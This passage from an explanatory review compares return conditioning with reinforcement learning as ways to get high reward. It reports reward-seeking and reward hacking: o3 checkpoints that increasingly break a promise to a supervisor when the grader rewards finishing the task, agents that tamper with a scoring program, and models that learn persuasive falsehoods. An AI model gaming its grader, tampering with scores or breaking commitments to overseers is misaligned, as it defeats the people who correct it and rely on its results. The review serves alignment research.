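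Repeated training on successes also blurs the line between imitation and reward as the training objective. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* considers a policy that takes one small training step on its own successful episodes, then collects new ones. Let ρ be the policy's success rate and ℓ the imitation loss on its successful episodes. At the moment when the policy and its data match,

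$$-\nabla \ell = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla \rho$$

The step that best imitates recent successes points in the same direction as the step that most increases the success rate, so the procedure is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, except for the size of the steps. With a fixed log, the two directions differ after the first step because the policy no longer matches the data. Further training then moves the policy towards a fixed target that stays close to the behaviour of the policy that produced the log.

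A policy trained once on a fixed log is therefore a poor candidate for having reward as a goal. When a way of getting more reward has no drawback but is rare in the log, the policy leaves it unused, and it chooses actions as if it could not rely on itself later. A policy trained on its own results increasingly behaves like an agent with that goal. This does not prove that anything inside the network represents the goal, but the same is true of any agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, where the disagreement between Turner and the textbook view began.

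### Testing a model's response to what graders reward

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, offer a behavioural test for models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They change those beliefs and check whether the behaviour changes to match. This is close to the new-route test, since a model that seeks reward should change its behaviour when the way to earn reward changes.

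The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred a certain behaviour and that the developer or users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Without the opposing preference, the result would be ambiguous, because a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers would not work well, because a capable model may recognise a test.

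They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish the work.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
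| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version followed the grader far more closely than the early one. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, also tended to gain influence during training. The balance of influence between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

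Having reward as an input seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for having it as a goal. These models had no input for a requested return, so Ringer's argument that a model cannot pursue reward because it never sees any fails in practice for at least this training run. A model that knows enough about its training can represent the grader without a designer supplying a number. The corridor policy does receive a number for reward at every step, but it shows no sign of seeking reward beyond that number.

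The test does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method gave reliable results. If a new model showed no effect, they could not tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or had not learned the content of the documents.

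## Whether asking for high reward is safer than training for it

A score rarely measures exactly what people want, and an agent can sometimes raise it by cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes cheating more likely whenever it raises the score. Marks argues in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that asking a conditioned policy for a high score is safer, because the policy stays close to the way people behave.

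Marks compares the problem to producing a picture of a cat. If a program adjusts an image to maximise a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers and ears. A generative model trained on captioned pictures produces a normal picture when given the caption "cat". Similarly, an agent that maximises a score may bring about a strange situation in which the score happens to be very high, while a policy trained on human episodes should act like a person who scores well.

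A log of human behaviour also reflects values that the score leaves out. If people never knock over vases while they work, a policy trained on their episodes is unlikely to do so, even if breaking vases loses no points. The same should hold for score-raising tricks that people don't use. Because the policy learns from a log, it does not have to try dangerous actions to find out that they are dangerous.

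Marks calls these arguments suggestive sketches and lists several weaknesses. The policy may do something new in an unfamiliar situation. Cheating may differ from honest work by only a few actions, so a small error in the network could cause it. The method does not rule out a network with hidden goals of its own. It also needs people who can demonstrate the task safely, even if badly, whereas RLHF only needs people who can judge the results. A policy that imitates people well will not do much better than the best of them, so Marks wants to continue training it on its own results.

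### Three ways to ask for a high score

Marks describes three ways to set the request. The user can ask for a fixed score that would be good enough, which makes the agent a *satisficer*. The user can ask for a score in the top few percent of past episodes, which makes it a *quantilizer*. Or a program can draw episodes at random from the log's distribution, with exponentially more weight on high scores. Marks prefers the second and is most nervous about the third, because a high enough score can outweigh any degree of rarity.

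The third option is equivalent to a common form of reinforcement learning. Let π₀(τ) be the probability of an episode τ under a policy that imitates the log without any request, and r(τ) its score. The exponential weighting gives

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. To sample from this distribution with a Decision Transformer, a program first draws a return R with probability proportional to P(R)e^{R/β}, then asks the policy for R. Without randomness in the environment, the policy reproduces each logged episode with return R with probability π₀(τ)/P(R). The two factors of P(R) cancel, which leaves π*.

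Now consider reinforcement learning that starts from π₀ and pays a penalty for moving away from it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL term is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's own episodes. Taking logarithms in the definition of π* gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

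The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π*. Penalised reinforcement learning and exponential weighting therefore have the same target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward determines how strong the evidence is for each episode. The match requires a deterministic environment, because an agent can change how often it takes an action but not how often that action turns out well.

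### A score that an agent can tamper with

Suppose a log contains 1,000 episodes. In 990 of them, the agent works honestly, and its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 90. In the other 10, it tampers with the scoring program and gets 100 without doing anything useful. The table shows the result of each kind of request if the policy has learned the log exactly.

| Request | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
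|---|---|---|
| Exactly 85 | 0% | 85 |
| The best sixth of episodes | 6% | 84 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 10 | 20% | 84 |
| The best 5% of episodes | 20% | 91 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 5 | 57% | 94 |
| Exactly 100 | 100% | 100 |

The same trained network does only honest work when asked for a reward of 85 and only tampers when asked for 100. A request for 95 matches no episode, so the network might do either. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty would tamper every time once it had discovered how.

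The first three requests give nearly the same average score but different amounts of tampering, so how the user asks matters as well as how much they ask for. The exact request does best here only because tampering always gives 100, whereas the cheating Gwern described could produce any requested score. The developer can also reduce tampering under penalised reinforcement learning by capping the score at 90 before training, which lowers the rate from 20% to 8% for β = 10.

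A quantilizer, which samples from the best fraction q of episodes, can make any behaviour at most 1/q times as common as it was in the log. Exponential weighting has no such limit. With q at 5%, the limit is a factor of 20, and tampering in the table increased by exactly that much. By the same reasoning, an exact request for R has a limit of 1/P(R), so low return coverage weakens this protection as well. The limit applies to selection among whole episodes. An agent that instead picked from the best tenth of actions at each of ten steps could make some sequences of actions ten billion times as common.

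*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes choosing how hard to optimise based on how reliable the score is on ordinary cases. It credits Marks and Charlie Steiner, among others, with noticing that conditioned generative models already behave like such "soft" optimisers. If human raters supply the score, a reply as good as people regularly manage should exploit the raters' mistakes less than the highest-scoring reply possible. But this advantage shrinks as the request becomes more extreme, because the highest-scoring behaviour is the problem whether the model is asked for high reward or trained for it.

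LawrenceC, a commenter on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), gives an example in which exponential weighting does much worse than asking for a high score. A million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a score of 100,000. A model asked for a score above 99 picks the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 tries. With exponential weighting, β must be about 7,200 to keep that sentence to half of the output. At that setting, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training hardly improves the ordinary output.

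### When the policy trains on its own results

Marks warns that an agent that trains on its own episodes for long enough could come to treat cheating as normal and high-scoring. The quantilizer's limit shows how quickly this could happen. In Marks's earlier example, with one cheating episode in 10,000 and a request for the top 5%, 0.2% of new episodes involve cheating after one round. If each round's episodes replace the old ones, the share rises to 4%, 80% and 100% over the next three rounds.

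Marks suggests keeping a fixed share of human episodes in the data, such as half. If those episodes contain no tampering, each round multiplies the share of tampering by 10 instead of 20. The share then goes from 0.2% to 2%, 20% and 100%, so the policy still always tampers after four rounds. Human episodes would have to make up at least 95% of the data to stop the growth, which would leave little room for improvement.

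The slow start may still be useful because it gives people time to respond. With 10,000 episodes per round, about 20 would involve tampering after the first round, and people could find and penalise some of them before tampering became common. Marks places more hope in this kind of feedback than in the method being safe without supervision. The feedback depends on people recognising the cheating, which is hardest when the cheating involves deceiving them.

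### Whether conditioning differs in kind

The equivalence makes it harder to argue that conditioning is safer in principle. A developer can make the quantilizer's distribution the target of penalised reinforcement learning by rewarding episodes above a threshold with 1 and all others with 0, then shrinking β towards zero. Any remaining difference between the two methods must come from how training approaches that target.

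The commenter davidad argued under Buck's post that this difference matters. Raters tend to prefer an impressive but false argument to "I don't know". In ordinary text, well-argued answers are also more likely to be true, and selecting among a model's outputs preserves some of that connection. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and may strengthen whatever makes answers persuasive without making them truer.

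Marks worked out a toy version with two colleagues. In it, a model combines three skills with weights that add up to 1. The first skill makes answers both true and persuasive, the second only true, and the third only persuasive. Suppose the weights are equal, the skills' average strengths are 3, 3 and 6, and each strength has a standard deviation of 3. The average answer then has a persuasiveness of (3 + 6)/3 = 3 and a truth score of (3 + 3)/3 = 2.

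Asking for a persuasiveness of 6 selects answers in which the first and third skills both did unusually well, which raises the average truth score to 3.5. If reinforcement learning can change only the weights, it puts all the weight on the third skill. The resulting answers also average 6 for persuasiveness, but their truth score is 0.

Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, replied that the result depends on what this model can do. Changing its weights cannot make it more persuasive and more truthful at once, whereas conditioning can pick from many samples, and about one answer in sixty is that persuasive. Christiano argued that with a penalty for leaving the starting distribution, only such a limit can make the two methods differ. Marks also doubted that the toy model explains the cheating seen in practice, because choosing the best of many samples causes problems there but not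 in the model.

Another commenter, Erik Jenner, suspected that filtering looks safer mainly because people never filter hard enough to satisfy raters as well as a fine-tuned model does. A fair test would compare the methods at the same score. In the tampering example, the exact request passes that test at a score of 85, but no method can honestly average 100.

Christiano raised a broader doubt in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A reader had argued that a purely predictive model is relatively safe because it reflects the world its text came from, and that RLHF distorts that reflection. Christiano replied that almost all the differences the reader described already arise from supervised fine-tuning, and that it felt like "kind of magical thinking" to suppose that predicting internet text has a safety property that predicting human demonstrators lacks. Christiano accepted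 one narrower concern, that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even if that means harming the raters' judgement.

In the same discussion, Marks qualified the case for conditioning, arguing that training a model on rated outputs and then asking for "GOOD" ones would probably make it imitate goal-directed characters as much as a policy-gradient method would. The best outputs probably come from moments when the model happened to imitate a useful character, and useful characters tend to pursue goals.

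*Using predictors in corrigible systems* defends predictive models by distinguishing a character's goals from those of the model writing the text. A perfect predictor might write out a schemer's plan but would have no reason to hide anything from people inspecting its internal activity. Any bias towards a later goal would make its next prediction worse. Adding a token that specifies high reward would not change this, because the token is just more context for the prediction.

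The post illustrates the point with two models that give the same answers. The first gets a reward when a probe of its internal activity indicates that it is being truthful. The second learns only to predict the first model's answers. Training rewards the first model for changing its internal activity to satisfy the probe, so the probe should be more trustworthy on the second.

This is a real difference between the training methods, but it makes dangerous behaviour easier to detect rather than less common. A perfect predictor asked for a reward of 100 in the tampering example would still tamper. According to the post, real models may also fall short of the ideal it describes, particularly when they train on their own outputs or have to predict their own future predictions. Those are the conditions under which a return-conditioned policy would outperform its logged data.

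### Whether RLHF is itself a form of conditioning

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of large language models. But they count prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as possible ways to condition a model, so their claim does not rank return conditioning above RLHF.

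In *Interactions with other approaches*, a section of the same work, Hubinger and colleagues discuss the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that a model tuned with RLHF still predicts text, but under some condition. The equivalence supports this hypothesis in the ideal case, where β sets the strength of the condition. They are unsure whether the hypothesis describes real training, which often uses a weak penalty or simply stops early.

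Even if the hypothesis is true, the developer may not know which condition training has imposed. A reward for helpfulness might lead the model to write as a very helpful AI or as an AI pretending to be helpful, and both would earn the same reward. A token for high helpfulness leaves the same ambiguity, because it marks text that scored well regardless of the reason.

Models tuned with reinforcement learning also tend to lose variety, repeating one successful kind of answer and dropping equally good ones that the ideal target π* would keep. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to the errors each one penalises. Supervised training mainly penalises a model for giving too little probability to things people do, while penalised reinforcement learning mainly penalises it for doing things people would not do.

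This counts against part of Marks's case. An imperfect imitator gives some probability to behaviour that no person would show, and the supervised loss does little to prevent this. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the reduction in variety might even improve safety.

Hubinger and colleagues see a benefit in Decision Transformers because a careful user can request exactly as much reward as the model can safely deliver, which makes the model a quantilizer. But they consider it more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when a careless user requests far more reward than appeared in its training data.

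### Experiments with flawed scores

Few experiments compare how far conditioning and reinforcement learning exploit the same flawed reward. In 2022, Marks proposed training a quantilizing policy and a penalised policy against the same fixed reward model to see how quickly each went wrong. The proposal was based on an earlier study in which training against a fixed reward model produced summaries that people disliked. Another proposal was to check whether a conditioned agent discovers a known trick for getting unlimited points in the Atari game Qbert.

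The closest result comes from Leo Gao and colleagues, whose work Buck and other commenters cite. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and so resembles asking for an answer in the top 1/N. Both methods used scores from a flawed reward model, while a second, "gold" reward model stood in for what people really want. At a given score from the flawed model, the gold score was similar for both methods, even though reinforcement learning had moved much further from the starting model. So distance from normal behaviour is not enough to tell how much a method has exploited a score. But best-of-N sampling involves no training, so the result does not show how a network that takes the score as an input would behave.

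In the toxicity tests described earlier, Quark and PPO trained against the same classifier, and people found little or no difference between their outputs. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise reports that conditioning a language model on reward performed about as well as PPO. It compared how well the methods performed, not how much they exploited flaws in the reward, so it doesn't show which is safer.

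Image models show that conditioning alone can exploit a flawed measure. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators that take reward scores as inputs. The table compares an ordinary generator with one that received only an aesthetic score and one that received seven scores, all set to the maximum. GenEval measures whether a picture contains what the user asked for.

| Generator | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
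|---|---|---|
| No reward input | 5.18 | 52 |
| Aesthetic score only | 6.65 | 33 |
| Seven scores | 6.28 | 57 |

Requesting the maximum aesthetic score made the pictures much less faithful to their prompts, although the training was supervised throughout. Using several scores avoided most of this damage. With a generator trained partly on synthetic captions, lowering the requested aesthetic score from the maximum to 0.625, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the GenEval score from 68 to 75, which supports the advice to ask for less. However, Dufour and colleagues also used guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the requested score, so conditioning without guidance might do less harm.

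Reinforcement learning fails in a similar way. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes training an image generator to raise HPSv2, a score that predicts human preferences. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed. When Dufour and colleagues conditioned a generator on HPSv2 alone, its GenEval score rose slightly, from 52 to 56. These results seem to favor conditioning, but the two projects used different generators and measured quality differently.

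Penalizing a model for diverging from its starting version does not seem to stop it from exploiting the reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the penalty slows the exploitation, but that image generators trained with and without it exploit the reward in similar ways once they reach the same reward level. Adding a second kind of reward helped, as it did with conditioning.

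*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on image-and-text tasks. When the reward checked only the format of answers about charts, reinforcement learning raised the reward 4.7-fold but accuracy only 1.1-fold. Cheating was especially common among answers that earned the reinforcement learning model more reward than the supervised model. This shows the danger of training for a bad reward, but the supervised model had no reward input, so nobody could ask it for high reward.

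*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that methods which train on a model's fresh outputs clearly did better than methods which use fixed data, in a setting where too much optimisation makes results worse. This suggests that learning from a fixed log does not automatically protect a model from a flawed measure. However, the fixed-data methods learned from preferences between answers rather than from requested scores, so the result may not carry over to return conditioning.

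How much protection a log gives probably depends on its contents. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on logs whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. On many standard logs, several methods, including the Decision Transformer, still learned to behave well. Li and colleagues explain that offline methods tend to stay within what the log covers, which in these logs mostly meant doing the task properly. They warn that if staying within a log favours bad behaviour, an agent could behave badly even with the right rewards, and that a broader log can make an agent more sensitive to wrong rewards.
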